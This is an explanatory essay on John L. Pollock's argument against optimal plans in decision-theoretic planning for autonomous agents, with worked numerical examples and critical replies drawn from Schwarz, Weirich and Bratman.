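# John L. Pollock's "Against Optimality" and decision-theoretic planning

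## Choosing single actions or whole plans

*Against Optimality* (2006) is a paper by the American philosopher John L. Pollock about how an autonomous agent, such as a robot exploring another planet, should decide what to do. Its subject is decision-theoretic planning, a field of artificial intelligence research in which agents choose courses of action by considering how good the results would be and how likely they are. Researchers in the field normally assumed that an agent should aim for an optimal plan, meaning that no alternative has a higher expected value. Pollock argued that an agent in the real world cannot have that aim and should instead keep improving the plans it has already adopted.

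Pollock (1940–2009) took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1965 and joined the University of Arizona in 1978, according to the St. Louis Park Historical Society's *John L. Pollock*. He wrote mainly on knowledge and reasoning, but he also built OSCAR, a computer program that he intended as the general design of a rational agent. OSCAR's distinguishing feature is its capacity for defeasible reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*. A conclusion is defeasible when it is reasonable to accept for now but can be withdrawn if new information or further reasoning counts against it. A robot that sees a box that looks red may conclude that the box is red, and should drop the conclusion if it learns that a red lamp lights the room. Pollock also built the program to test philosophy. He held that a correct theory of rationality must be able to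 support a working agent, and that many popular theories fail because nobody could implement them.

He brought the same attitude to decisions. In his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he asked what he should do "with all my actual cognitive limitations", rather than what an ideal agent would do. The first part of the book's ninth chapter, "Plans and Decisions", is called "Against Optimality". He also published papers under both titles. *Plans and Decisions* appeared in volume 57 of *Theory and Decision*, which bibliographies date to 2004 or 2005, and *Against Optimality* followed in *Computational Intelligence*. An earlier manuscript, *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003), gives much of the same argument in more technical detail.

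### The case for maximising expected value

Pollock's opponent is classical decision theory, a body of ideas that he traces to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. An agent faces a set of alternative actions. Each action may lead to various outcomes, exactly one of which will come about. The agent knows how good each outcome *O* would be, which is its utility U(O), and how probable it is if the agent performs action *A*, which is prob(O/A). The expected value of the action is then

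EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. A rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected value.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road or a long one. On the short road, it has a 90% chance of arriving early, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance of getting stuck, which is worth −30. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. On the long road, it will certainly arrive a little late, which is worth 7. The robot should take the long road, even though the short one would turn out better nine times in ten. If the chance of getting stuck fell to 5%, the short road's expected value would rise to 8 and the robot should switch.

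The rule has a good deal in its favour. It takes account of both stakes and chances, whereas a rule such as "do what will probably turn out best" ignores how bad the unlikely result is. It also gives better results over time. In a hundred deliveries with typical luck, the short road brings 600 and the long road 700. The deepest support comes from proofs by von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later by Savage. They began with conditions on preference that look hard to deny, for instance that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. They proved that an agent who meets all their conditions chooses as if it were maximising an expected value, so anyone who rejects the rule has to say which condition is wrong.

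Pollock accepted part of this. He favoured causal decision theory, a variant that counts an action's effects but not what the action is a sign of. If a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, the smoker has no reason to stop. He also thought that the formula needed repair because agents cannot always do what they choose. In a 2002 draft of *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* he imagined someone who would rather see a film than stay at home with a book, but who can reach the cinema only by bus and thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film ignores the possible strike because it covers only what happens if the person does go. Pollock proposed evaluating trying to go instead, and discounting the extra value of trying by the chance of being able to try at all. This changes how the agent scores a single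 action, whereas his argument about plans concerns whether single actions are the right things to score.

### Actions that interfere and actions that cooperate

For Pollock, a plan is a group of actions that an agent considers and chooses as a unit. The simplest kind is a sequence: heat the water, fetch a tea bag, put it in the pot, pour. Other plans leave the order of some steps open, or contain conditions such as "take the other road if this one is closed". Most plans that people and robots make are local plans, which have a limited scope and serve one goal or a few. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock called the ability to make and carry out plans the essence of a rational agent.

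In the abstract of *Plans and Decisions*, Pollock objects to classical decision theory on the general ground that agents must often choose actions in groups. The 2003 manuscript and the 2006 paper give two reasons for this, each with an example.

One reason is that actions interfere with each other. A delivery robot with a low battery has to decide whether to deliver a package before or after recharging, and where to recharge. If it considers these questions separately, the best order is to recharge first, and the best place may be the cheaper station on the far side of town. But the robot has other jobs over there that would keep it busy all afternoon, so if it follows both answers, the package waits for hours. It would do better to deliver first or to pay more at another station. (In the 2003 manuscript, a person has the same problem with a visit to the bank and a choice of restaurant.)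 Pollock grants that choosing one action at a time may be satisfactory in what Savage called "small worlds", where, unlike in the robot's case, decisions do not affect one another.

The other reason is that actions can work together. Suppose an agent must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit in the truck together, but the weight might damage the springs. Pollock gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 60 and delivering the silver is worth 40, each trip costs 5, and the overloaded truck has a 50% chance of needing a repair that costs 40.

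| Option | Value delivered | Expected cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone, one trip | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Silver alone, one trip | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Both together, one trip | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Carrying both loads together has the highest expected value of any single action. But if there is time for two trips, the agent should carry the gold and then the silver. Carrying the gold alone is sensible only as part of that plan, and an agent that compares only single trips will never do it. Pollock concludes that plans are the proper objects of rational choice, and that actions are rational because they belong to a well-chosen plan.

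"Cooperate" is slightly misleading here, because neither trip makes the other more valuable. On these figures, the trips are worth 55 and 35 separately and 90 together, and Pollock says in the 2003 manuscript that they serve unrelated goals. The agent goes wrong only because its list of options didn't include making both trips.

### Could a classical theorist get the truck right?

An obvious response is to count making both trips in turn as an option. The options in a well-drawn decision problem exclude one another, but the gold trip and the silver trip do not, since the truck can make both. The options should therefore be gold only, silver only, both at once, and both in turn. The last is worth 90, and the ordinary rule selects it. Savage's framework allows this, because he defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and two trips have such a function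 just as one trip does. Pollock's own remarks about action also help the classical theorist. In the 2002 draft he observes that making a cup of coffee takes a series of simpler actions, and that actions form a continuum from wiggling a finger to saving the world. If making coffee can be a single option, it is hard to see why making two trips cannot.

Pollock can accept the enlarged list and reply that using it concedes his point, since the agent is now evaluating plans, whatever they are called. He can also ask where the list came from. Some decision theorists had told him in conversation that their theory was an abstract mathematical one that left open what counts as an action. He answered in the 2002 draft that such a theory is not yet a theory of rational choice, and needs a second theory to specify what the agent should evaluate. His answer concerned actions that an agent may be unable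 to perform, but it applies equally well to plans.

The missing theory is not easy to supply. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that nobody can predict what a rational agent will do from its beliefs and desires without also knowing its options. Two of the conditions he proposes for options apply to the truck example. A course of action is an option only if some decision open to the agent would bring it about, and no option may be included in a more specific one. If "gold, then silver" is an option, "gold first" is not, because anyone who does the former also does the latter. But "gold, then silver" is an option only if deciding on it this morning would bring about the afternoon trip, which it would for a reliable robot but might not for someone who is apt to change their mind by then.

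McDermott (2008), in *Are Plans Necessary?*, describes the dispute in similar terms. He describes the classical view as one on which an agent takes whichever action available to it at a given time has the greatest expected utility. He considers an alternative on which the options are generally plans, "complex courses of action extending into the future". His references include *Plans and Decisions*.

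A classical theorist who wants to evaluate only actions available now can also reach the right answer by predicting the second trip. If the agent carries the gold this morning, it will probably carry the silver this afternoon, and that prospect is one of the consequences of carrying the gold. Let *p* be the probability of the second trip. With the figures above, carrying the gold first is worth 55 + 35*p*, which is more than the 75 for the overloaded truck whenever *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. This probability should be high, because once the gold has arrived, the silver trip adds 35 and staying put adds nothing, so a rational agent will go. An agent that can foresee its own choices will therefore make both trips, even if it applies the classical rule to one action at a time.

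Pollock blocks this route with a stipulation. In the 2003 manuscript he notes that classical decision theory does not specify whether an agent may perform more than one of its alternatives, and that if it may, the expected value of an action will reflect the chance that the agent performs others as well. He says nobody wants this, so he builds into each action the condition that the agent performs none of the alternatives. The gold trip is then worth only 55. But a classical theorist need not accept this condition, and an afternoon trip is not obviously an alternative to a morning one. The truck example therefore refutes a version of the theory that Pollock himself made stricter by adding the condition.

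The two methods would apparently seldom disagree if the agent could predict its later choices. In a 2021 blog post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz compares choosing a whole plan with choosing act by act, for ideally rational agents who learn nothing relevant along the way. He proves, for one form of causal decision theory and under some further assumptions, that if a plan is rational to choose, each of its steps is also rational to take when its turn comes. His main counterexample, for a different form of the theory, involves a predictor who fills a box with money according to what the agent will choose, which is a situation delivery robots rarely face. Surprisingly, the agent in that example does better by choosing act by act.

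Pollock can still argue that the limited agents he is interested in need to think in plans, even if the classical replies defeat his argument that classical decision theory is false. To know that it will make the second trip, the agent has to work out in advance what it will have reason to do this afternoon, so it has to think about the sequence anyway. An ideal agent could do that again before every action. An agent with little time and memory gains a great deal from settling the matter once, by adopting the two-trip plan and treating the afternoon trip as decided until it finds a reason against it.

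### Simple plan-based decision theory

If an agent should choose between plans, the natural next step is to apply the classical rule to plans instead of actions. The expected value of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the plan, and a rational agent adopts a plan if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Pollock calls this simple plan-based decision theory. He finds a hint of it in Savage. He also cites eleven publications on decision-theoretic planning from 1990 to 2000, including papers by Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks, and says they all take this form.

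Pollock expected these readers to answer his truck example with "Of course. So what?" because they had been evaluating plans all along. He objected that they took classical decision theory to justify the practice. In his strict version of the theory, the two conflict because the best plan has the truck carry the gold alone, which the classical rule forbids. A researcher who wants to use the classical formula to score plans would then first have to argue that the classical theory is wrong. On the more relaxed reading, where an agent may list two trips as one option or foresee the second, the researchers' confidence looks less misplaced, though someone still has to specify which plans count as options.

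Pollock allowed that designers might well build a successful mail-delivery robot on the simple theory if they kept the planning problem small and limited the plans the robot could consider. He objected to using the theory for an agent such as a planetary rover, whose only planning domain is the whole world and for which, he argued, there is no optimal plan.

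## Pollock's argument that there is no optimal plan to seek

In simple plan-based decision theory, an agent compares each plan with its competitors, so its choice depends on which plans count as competitors. Two plans compete strongly if carrying out one makes it impossible to carry out the other. Pollock thought this relation too narrow. He imagined an office robot that must copy a document and take the copy to either of two offices. The robot could visit both offices, so the two plans do not compete strongly, but it should not adopt both when only one copy is needed.

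He therefore proposed a wider relation, in which two plans compete weakly if merging them gives a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of them has alone. Pollock gives no figures, so suppose one copy is worth 12, a second copy is worth nothing, and delivery costs 2 to office 1 and 4 to office 2. The plans are then worth 10 and 8, and delivering to both offices is worth 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. Because 6 is less than 10, the plans compete weakly and the robot should choose between them.

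### Something borrowed, something blue

Classical decision theory has the agent pick one option from a set of alternatives. Weak competition does not supply such a set because it is not transitive. *A* can compete with *B*, and *B* with *C*, when *A* and *C* do not compete. Pollock's example is a wedding that calls for something borrowed and something blue, where two borrowed things or two blue things would be undesirable. Suppose the bride can choose from a borrowed handkerchief, a borrowed blue brooch and a blue ribbon she already owns. The handkerchief competes with the brooch because both are borrowed, and the brooch competes with the ribbon because both are blue. But the handkerchief and the ribbon do not compete, and together they meet both requirements. If the bride picked only one item from a set made up of the brooch and its competitors, she would miss that combination.

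Pollock therefore restated the theory without a fixed set of alternatives. In this version, it is rational to adopt a plan if and only if the plan has no weak competitor with a higher expected value. If the two deliveries are the only plans available, this rule gives the right result. The robot should go to office 1, because the plan to go to office 2 has a competitor with a higher expected value.

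The problem arises when the agent has other things to do as well. A planetary rover may discover that sand of a certain colour is powdery and bogs it down, and so have to change routes it had already chosen. It may see a sandstorm coming and acquire the new goal of finding shelter. It cannot redo all its planning each time this happens, so it has to make many local plans for separate goals. Pollock argued that the rule almost never lets an agent adopt a local plan.

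### Extending the losing plan

Suppose the office robot can also recharge its battery, which adds 5 to the value of any plan. Going to office 2 and recharging is then worth 13, more than the 10 for going to office 1. It competes weakly with going to office 1, because merging the two plans gives both deliveries and a recharge, worth only 11. The rule therefore forbids the robot to adopt the plan for office 1, merely because it could combine the worse delivery with an unrelated errand. The rule also forbids going to office 2 and recharging, since going to office 1 and recharging is worth 15. If the robot could also collect the post, for a gain of 4, then going to office 2 with both errands would be worth 17 and would rule out the plan worth 15.

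| Plan | Expected value | A weak competitor worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Office 2 | 8 | Office 1 (10) |
| Office 1 | 10 | Office 2 and recharge (13) |
| Office 2 and recharge | 13 | Office 1 and recharge (15) |
| Office 1 and recharge | 15 | Office 2, recharge and post (17) |
| Office 2, recharge and post | 17 | Office 1, recharge and post (19) |

The two deliveries differ in value by 2, so adding a goal worth more than 2 to the lower-valued delivery makes a better plan than the higher-valued delivery alone. If there is always another such goal, no local plan satisfies the rule, and the rule implies that the robot should do nothing. Pollock considered this absurd and rejected the rule.

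The argument needs a small repair, because adding an errand sometimes removes the competition. Suppose a second copy were worth 3 instead of nothing. Delivering to both offices would be worth 9, so the two simple plans would still compete weakly. But merging "office 1" with "office 2 and recharge" would be worth 14, more than either plan alone, so those two would not compete. Pollock says only that the extra plan must be "well chosen". He could avoid the problem by starting from a plan that rules out office 1, such as staying away from that office all day. Extra errands cannot remove strong competition, and enough of them would make this plan worth more than 10.

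A more natural complaint is that the comparison is unfair, because going to office 1 beats going to office 2 by 2 points whether the robot recharges in both cases or in neither. Pollock considered a related objection, that a plan merging two unrelated goals is not a proper object of choice, and answered that the truck example depends on such a plan. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts the truck example, but it does not rule out comparing only plans that serve the same goals.

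Pollock gives a better answer in his remarks on Markov decision processes. In these models the world is in one of a set of states, each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and a policy specifies an action for every state. Some people had suggested to Pollock that planners using these models avoid his problem. He replied that a designer can find the best policy for a small problem, but the best policy for a larger problem may not contain it. Suppose the charger is next to office 2, so that combining the two errands saves 3. Going to office 2 and recharging is then worth 16, while going to office 1 and recharging is worth 15. Office 1 is the better choice if the robot considers only the delivery, but office 2 is better once it also considers its battery. Comparing plans with the same goals shows which plan is best for each list of goals, but somebody still has to decide how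 many goals to include.

### Universal plans

One way to settle that question is to use a universal plan, which specifies what the agent should do in every possible situation for the rest of its existence. An agent cannot add another errand to such a plan, and any two universal plans compete strongly because they prescribe different things. Pollock grants that comparing them by expected value and choosing the best seems plausible at first. Savage considered the idea and rejected it because the world is too complex.

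To show how complex a universal plan would be, Pollock imagines an agent that can consider only 300 properties, far fewer than people do. Each situation either has or lacks each property, so the agent can distinguish 2^300, or about 10^90, situations, and a universal plan must prescribe the best action for every one. He cites an estimate that the universe contains 10^78 elementary particles, so there would be about a trillion situations per particle.

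The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* also arrives at 2^300, but as the number of possible plans for a week in which a person makes 300 decisions with two options each. Any one of those plans would fit on a few pages, and the difficulty is comparing them all. In Pollock's version, a single plan has 2^300 entries, so the agent could not even write one out entry by entry. With two actions available in each situation, there would be 2^(2^300) universal plans.

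An agent might not need to write out a separate entry for every situation. "If the battery is nearly flat, recharge" is one line, but with 300 two-valued properties it covers half of all the situations. Pollock's own puzzle about greasy blocks, which people solve easily, has even more states than his 300-property world. So a good universal plan need not be too long to find just because there are so many situations. Pollock accepts that general descriptions may help if the world is well behaved. He calls it "preposterous" to suppose that they would let a real agent find a universal plan for the real world, but he does not prove that this is impossible. In *Locally Global Planning*, Pollock (2000) had conjectured that planning with Markov models would remain unfeasible in complex domains, and "conjecture" seems a more accurate description of the claim.

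A defender of optimality could also accept that nobody can find the best universal plan and conclude that all real agents are irrational to some degree. In the 2003 manuscript, Pollock asks what such a theory of rationality would be good for. He holds that a theory that requires the impossible cannot be correct.

This principle is plausible for duties. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bystander who cannot lift a ten-ton truck off an injured man has no duty to lift it. The principle is less plausible for other standards. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, discussed in the same article, argue that some standards for belief lie beyond normal human limits. A mother may be psychologically unable to believe that her son is guilty of a crime, even though her evidence supports his guilt. An optimal plan could similarly be a standard for judging an agent's plans even if the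 agent has no duty to find it.

### Reasoning that never finishes

Pollock has another argument that does not depend on counting situations. He says most AI research assumed that an agent could finish all the relevant reasoning before it acted, and he argues that this never happens outside toy problems. An agent that reasons about the world needs at least first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". No procedure can determine, for every statement in this logic, whether it follows from a given set of premises. A program can list the statements that do follow, but an agent waiting for a particular statement may wait forever.

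Defeasible reasoning is harder still, because a conclusion stands only if no reason against it turns up. David Israel and Raymond Reiter observed in 1980 that no program can even list all and only the correct conclusions of such reasoning. Pollock had shown that, if the agent's rules of reasoning are well behaved, the set of conclusions belongs to the class logicians call Δ₂. For a set in this class, a program can test whether a given conclusion belongs to it by giving an answer and revising it a finite number of times until it is right. But there is no general way to tell whether the latest revision was the last.

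This difficulty arises even in planning without probabilities. Suppose a robot unlocks a door now to go through it later. Anything that would lock the door in the meantime threatens the plan. If the robot has to reason about its surroundings to discover threats, there is no general procedure for deciding whether something is a threat. Pollock showed in 1998 that, in that case, no program can list all and only the pairs of planning problems and their correct solutions.

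Pollock concludes that an agent has to act on the best plan it has found so far and be prepared to replace it. Even if an optimal plan existed, the agent could never know it had found it, because the reasoning required never ends.

That last claim is too strong. These results rule out a general test for optimality, but an agent can still recognise an optimal plan in particular cases. If the office robot knows that one delivery and a recharge are the only worthwhile things to do, it can prove that no plan is worth more than 15. Doing both is worth at most 12 + 5, minus at least 2 for making the delivery, and recharging alone is worth only 5. Such a proof requires an upper limit on what the agent could achieve. A rover on an unexplored planet is unlikely to know a limit low enough to be useful, so Pollock's claim probably holds for the agents that interest him.

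### Does an optimal plan exist?

Pollock argues that no optimal plan exists, that a real agent could not find one, and that an agent that had found one could not recognise it. He does not always give these claims equal weight. In *Against Optimality*, he says that optimality is not even well defined outside toy problems, and treats the difficulty of finding an optimal plan as a secondary objection. In the abstract of *Thinking about Acting*, he says that there "may be" no optimal master plans. A master plan combines all the plans an agent has adopted but not yet carried out. In the abstract of *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, he says only that a realistic agent cannot have the objective of finding optimal plans.

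The claim that no optimal plan exists is the most vulnerable. Suppose a robot will operate for *T* steps, with *a* possible actions and *o* possible observations at each step. It acts once at the start and then again after each observation. A universal plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the robot might have made so far, and the number of such sequences is

N = 1 + *o* + *o*² + … + *o*^(*T*−1).

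There are *a*^N universal plans, one for each way to fill in the actions. With two actions, two observations and three steps, N is 7 and there are 128 plans. With ten steps, N is 1,023 and there are about 10^308 plans. Because the number is always finite, if each plan has a definite expected value, at least one plan is optimal, meaning that no other has a higher value. Letting the robot toss coins would not change this, because the expected value of a randomised plan is an average of the values of plans without coin tosses.

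An optimal plan may not exist when there are infinitely many possible plans. In a well-known puzzle, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every year. Whatever year the immortal chooses to drink it, the following year would be better, but never drinking it would be worst of all. An actual robot has only finitely many possible plans, because its digital sensors have finitely many readings, its motors accept finitely many commands, and it will wear out after a finite number of steps.

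Pollock says that plans can be arbitrarily complex and that an agent that can construct one plan for a goal can typically construct infinitely many. But for a finite robot, these infinitely many plans describe only finitely many ways of behaving, so the series that began with the two deliveries must end. The last plan in the series takes account of everything worthwhile the robot could ever do, which makes it a universal plan or close to one.

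The argument from extending plans still refutes the rule it was aimed at. Under that rule, the robot may not adopt a plan for a single delivery until it has planned more or less its whole existence, and no real agent can work that way. But the rule fails because the robot could not find or recognise the optimal plan, so the refutation depends mostly on Pollock's secondary objection.

Whether optimal plans exist matters for the reply about ideal rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if Pollock is right that there are none, even an ideal agent with unlimited time would have no optimal plan to choose, and a theory of ideal agents could not represent one. It compares this to the idea that there may be no fastest possible ideal marathon runner. If an optimal universal plan does exist, an ideal agent could choose it, and a philosopher could judge real agents by how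 close they come to its expected value. Pollock would then have to rely on his argument that a theory of rationality should guide real agents.

### Choosing the best of the salient options

The philosopher Paul Weirich defends a form of optimization that real agents can manage. He proposes that an agent optimize among its salient options, roughly the ones that stand out to it, instead of among all possible options. If the office robot has thought of combining each delivery with a recharge, it compares 15 with 13 and goes to office 1. The set of salient options is small and finite, so it contains a best option, and the robot can find that option and know that it is the best. Weirich argues that this approach has the virtues of Pollock's locally global planning without some of its drawbacks.

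Pollock had already accepted part of this in the 2003 manuscript. He wrote that if an agent could always choose from a manageably small set of plans, optimality would be well defined and choosing the best plan would seem sensible. But he denied that an agent could limit its choice this way outside toy problems. Suppose the robot has thought only of "office 1" and "office 2 and recharge". The better of these is worth 13, but with a little more thought the robot would find a plan worth 15. Optimizing among salient options gives good results only if good options are salient, so a complete theory would have to include an account of when an agent should stop and look for more options.

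Pollock's agent has the same limitation, because it too can adopt only plans that it has thought of. Weirich's proposal has an advantage when several improvements come to mind together. Under Pollock's principle, it is rational to make any change that raises the expected value of the master plan. A robot that had adopted no other plans could therefore rationally switch from a plan worth 10 to one worth 13, even if it had also thought of one worth 15. Weirich's robot would choose the plan worth 15.

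Weirich's reply is a good answer to the suggestion that limited agents should give up maximizing altogether. But it does not restore the aim that Pollock attacked, since a plan that beats every salient alternative may still be worse than one the agent has overlooked. Weirich largely concedes that a real agent cannot seek a plan that no possible alternative surpasses, and he recommends that decision theory adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements when optimizing among all options is unrealistic.

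## Locally global planning: improving a master plan piece by piece

Even if a real agent cannot look for an optimal plan, it needs a way to tell whether a new plan is worth adopting. Pollock begins with an agent that has no plans and has just thought of its first. Its only other option is to do nothing, so it should adopt the plan if the plan's expected value is positive. The next plan is harder to judge, because the two plans may affect each other. A plan that uses a lot of power is less likely to work if earlier plans will have drained the battery. Recharging is worth little if the agent is about to replace the battery. A new plan that looks good on its own may also ruin an old one that was worth more.

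Pollock therefore evaluates the master plan, which merges all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If the agent has adopted 30 plans, each with ten steps of the form "if *X* is true, do *A*", the master plan contains 300 prescriptions. A universal plan covering every combination of those 300 conditions would need 2^300 prescriptions. The master plan is still large for a planning program. In the 2000 paper, Pollock thought that a sophisticated agent might have 1,000 local plans averaging ten steps each, while a leading program of the time, BLACKBOX, could find a plan of 105 steps. An agent therefore has to build its master plan from local plans and change a few of them at a time.

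Unlike local plans, master plans can be compared by expected value. A local plan leaves out other things the agent could do, so a rival plan can have a higher expected value just because it adds an unrelated errand. An agent has only one master plan at a time, and it includes everything the agent has decided to do. For Pollock, the expected value of a master plan is how much better the agent expects the world to be if it adopts that plan.

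This overlooks the plans that the agent will make later. Suppose one job is worth 10 and would occupy a robot all afternoon, while another is worth 9 and takes an hour. The long job gives the better master plan, but the short one leaves time for work that has not come up yet. Pollock's account of contingency planning suggests a remedy. Someone crossing tiger country carries a gun in case a tiger appears, and Pollock proposes that an agent plan for such possible goals by discounting their value by the chance that they will arise. If there is a 50% chance of a later job worth 8, keeping time free for it is worth 4, so the short job is worth 13 in total and the long job 10. To make this estimate, the agent needs some idea of what may come up.

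### Changing several plans at once

Let *M* be the master plan, *C* a change to it, and *M*Δ*C* the master plan after the change. The marginal expected value of the change is

MEV(*C*, *M*) = EV(*M*Δ*C*) − EV(*M*).

Pollock's principle of locally global planning is that it is rational to change the master plan if and only if the change has a positive marginal expected value. An agent starts with an empty master plan and applies the principle in an endless loop. It chooses a possible change, tries to calculate the change's marginal expected value, makes the change if that value is positive, and then chooses another.

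The principle covers changes, not just additions, because an agent often has to drop one plan to benefit from another. In one of Pollock's examples, a robot truck has a plan for getting petrol and then discovers a cheaper station. Suppose a full tank is worth 20, driving to each station costs 4, and the fuel costs 8 at the old station and 6 at the new one. The old plan is then worth 8 and the new one 10. If the truck added the new plan and kept the old one, it would visit both stations to fill one tank. After subtracting at least 6 for fuel and 8 for the two drives, that would be worth at most 6, so the truck should add the new plan and delete the old one.

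Sometimes the agent must also add plans together. Suppose the truck has to move gold and silver, with the same figures as before, and getting petrol does not affect the deliveries.

| Change considered | Expected value afterwards | MEV | Make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one trip with both loads | 75 | +75 | Yes |
| Replace it with the gold trip | 55 | −20 | No |
| Replace it with the gold trip and the silver trip | 90 | +15 | Yes |
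| Add petrol from the old station | 98 | +8 | Yes |
| Add petrol from the new station as well | at most 96 | at most −2 | No |
| Replace the old station with the new one | 100 | +2 | Yes |

Replacing the overloaded trip with the silver trip alone would be even worse, with a value of 35. Each new trip lowers the value of the master plan unless the agent adds the other one too. Pollock had made the same point in 2000, using a load of lead instead of silver. If the truck had to leave before its controller thought of making two trips, it would carry both loads at once and risk damaging its springs. Pollock accepts that this will sometimes happen.

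### Do the values of plans add up?

Calculating the expected value of a master plan with thousands of steps before and after every change would be a huge task. Pollock makes it manageable with four "pivotal planning assumptions", all of them defeasible:

1. The rough local plans that an agent first constructs normally have positive expected values.
2. Ordinarily, the expected value of two merged plans is the sum of their separate expected values.
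3. Reasoning that the agent can afford will reveal the exceptions.
4. The agent can often repair the plans involved without planning again from scratch.

Pollock argues that rough plans are usually worth having because of how an agent constructs them. The agent starts from something valuable, asks what would bring it about, and works backwards until it reaches conditions that already hold. If it also keeps track of costs, the resulting plan will probably be worth more than doing nothing, which would not be true of plans assembled at random. Some planning programs were faster than this method, but they needed complete information about their surroundings. Pollock remarks that to use one to plan how to adopt a kitten, he would need to know about every kitten in the world.

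The claim that values add up does most of the work. If it holds, the marginal expected value of adding a plan is just the plan's own expected value, and the agent need not recalculate anything else. Pollock divides it into a claim about probabilities and a claim about utilities. An action *A* gives the agent a certain chance of reaching a goal *G*. The agent may assume, until it finds a reason to think otherwise, that some further fact *R* makes no difference:

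prob(*G*/*A*&*R*) = prob(*G*/*A*).

The utility of a state of affairs *S* in circumstances *K* is the amount that *S* adds, U(*S*&*K*) − U(*K*), and the agent may assume that this equals U(*S*). The assumption can fail. For example, vanilla ice cream is less enjoyable after a dill pickle. But Pollock argues that if values changed too often with circumstances, nobody could work out the value of a complex outcome from the values of its parts, and decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible. This shows that agents need the assumption, but not that it is usually true. He also argues that a state of affairs causes its associated value, and that people reasonably presume that one thing does not affect another until they have evidence that it does.

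Pollock later gave the claim about probabilities a mathematical basis. According to the abstracts on his *Publications* page (2013), he used theorems about proportions in very large sets to argue that certain inferences from known probabilities to unknown ones are correct with probability 1. He concluded that it is reasonable to assume statistical independence when there is no information to the contrary. However, an agent does have such information about its own plans, because they all use the same body, battery and hours of the day.

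Suppose a rover's battery lasts eight hours. Each of four jobs is worth 10 if finished and nothing otherwise, and is equally likely to take two hours or three. The rover will certainly finish two jobs. It will finish a third unless all three are slow, a 1/8 chance, so the third job adds 8.75 to the plan's expected value. It will finish a fourth only if all four are quick, a 1/16 chance, so the fourth adds about 0.6. The jobs' separate values sum to 40, but the master plan containing all four has an expected value of only about 29.4. If running out of battery before the work is done subtracts another 5, adding the fourth job lowers the master plan's expected value by about 3.4.

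The formula for marginal expected value handles this case correctly, but the shortcut of adding up values doesn't. Checking pairs of plans for conflicts would not help, because any two of the jobs fit easily into eight hours. In 2000, Pollock proposed that an agent should merge plans it finds to be interdependent, evaluate them as a group, and enlarge the group if it finds more. With 30 plans there are over a billion possible groups, but the rover doesn't have to search them, since it can keep a running total of the hours it has committed and check each new job against that. This works for resources that the agent knows about and can measure. On the whole, adding up values is a good default only when the agent has time and power to spare.

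Plans can also be worth more in combination than the sum of their separate values. With the charger next to office 2, going there and recharging is worth 16, although the separate values add up to 13. A robot that was planning to go to office 1 and recharge, for a total of 15, would miss the better plan if it looked only for conflicts. Pollock called such gains the "good kind" of interference and wanted agents to search for them as well.

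Pollock suggests that the agent find the exceptions by searching its master plan for anything that would change a probability or utility on which the new plan relies. He thinks it is clear that programmers can write procedures for this, but admits that it "remains to be seen" whether the procedures can be made efficient. His own result about threats also means that no general procedure can establish that the agent has found every problem.

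The case for repairs rests mainly on experience with older planning programs, which already fixed plans in similar ways. A merged plan may leave the order of its steps open, and Pollock gives such a plan the value of its worst order, so the agent can often improve it by ruling out bad orders. The agent can also add a step. If the rover recharges after its second job, which lowers the plan's value by 1, it will finish all four jobs, and the master plan is worth 39. When no repair works, the agent has to give up one of the plans.

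### Good enough for now

Pollock compares his proposal with satisficing, an idea from Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited information and time. A satisficer sets a standard in advance and takes the first option that meets it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room for less than $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. They look at rooms one by one and book the first that qualifies, so they may pass up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one.

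An agent that follows Pollock's principle starts with a lower standard than a satisficer but never stops looking for a better plan. Suppose a satisficing office robot wants a plan worth at least 12. It rejects going to office 1, which is worth 10, accepts going to office 2 and recharging, which is worth 13, and then stops. Pollock's robot would accept the plan worth 10 because it is better than nothing, then replace it with the plan worth 13, and replace that with one worth 15 if it found one.

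This avoids the difficulty of setting a standard. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who buys the first car on the lot has set the standard too low, and working out the right one may be as hard as finding the best car. But a satisficer has a rule for when to stop searching, which Pollock's agent lacks.

### Plans that limit what an agent considers

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and the computer scientist Martha Pollack gave existing plans a different role, proposing that an agent use them to avoid thinking about most of its options. The agent checks whether each new option is compatible with its plans, considers those that are, and normally ignores the rest. A separate mechanism overrides this filter when an incompatible option looks important enough to consider anyway.

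Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. If Rosie arrives and finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning it up again is much cheaper. If Rosie finds that it could repair the old tube, reconsidering may be a mistake even though repair is slightly better. For example, if repair is worth 1 more than replacement, but working this out delays other jobs and loses 2, Rosie would do better to replace the tube without reconsidering. They argue that no design can make a robot reconsider in all and only the cases where doing so is worthwhile. Making the robot less willing to waste time on reconsidering also makes it more likely to miss improvements.

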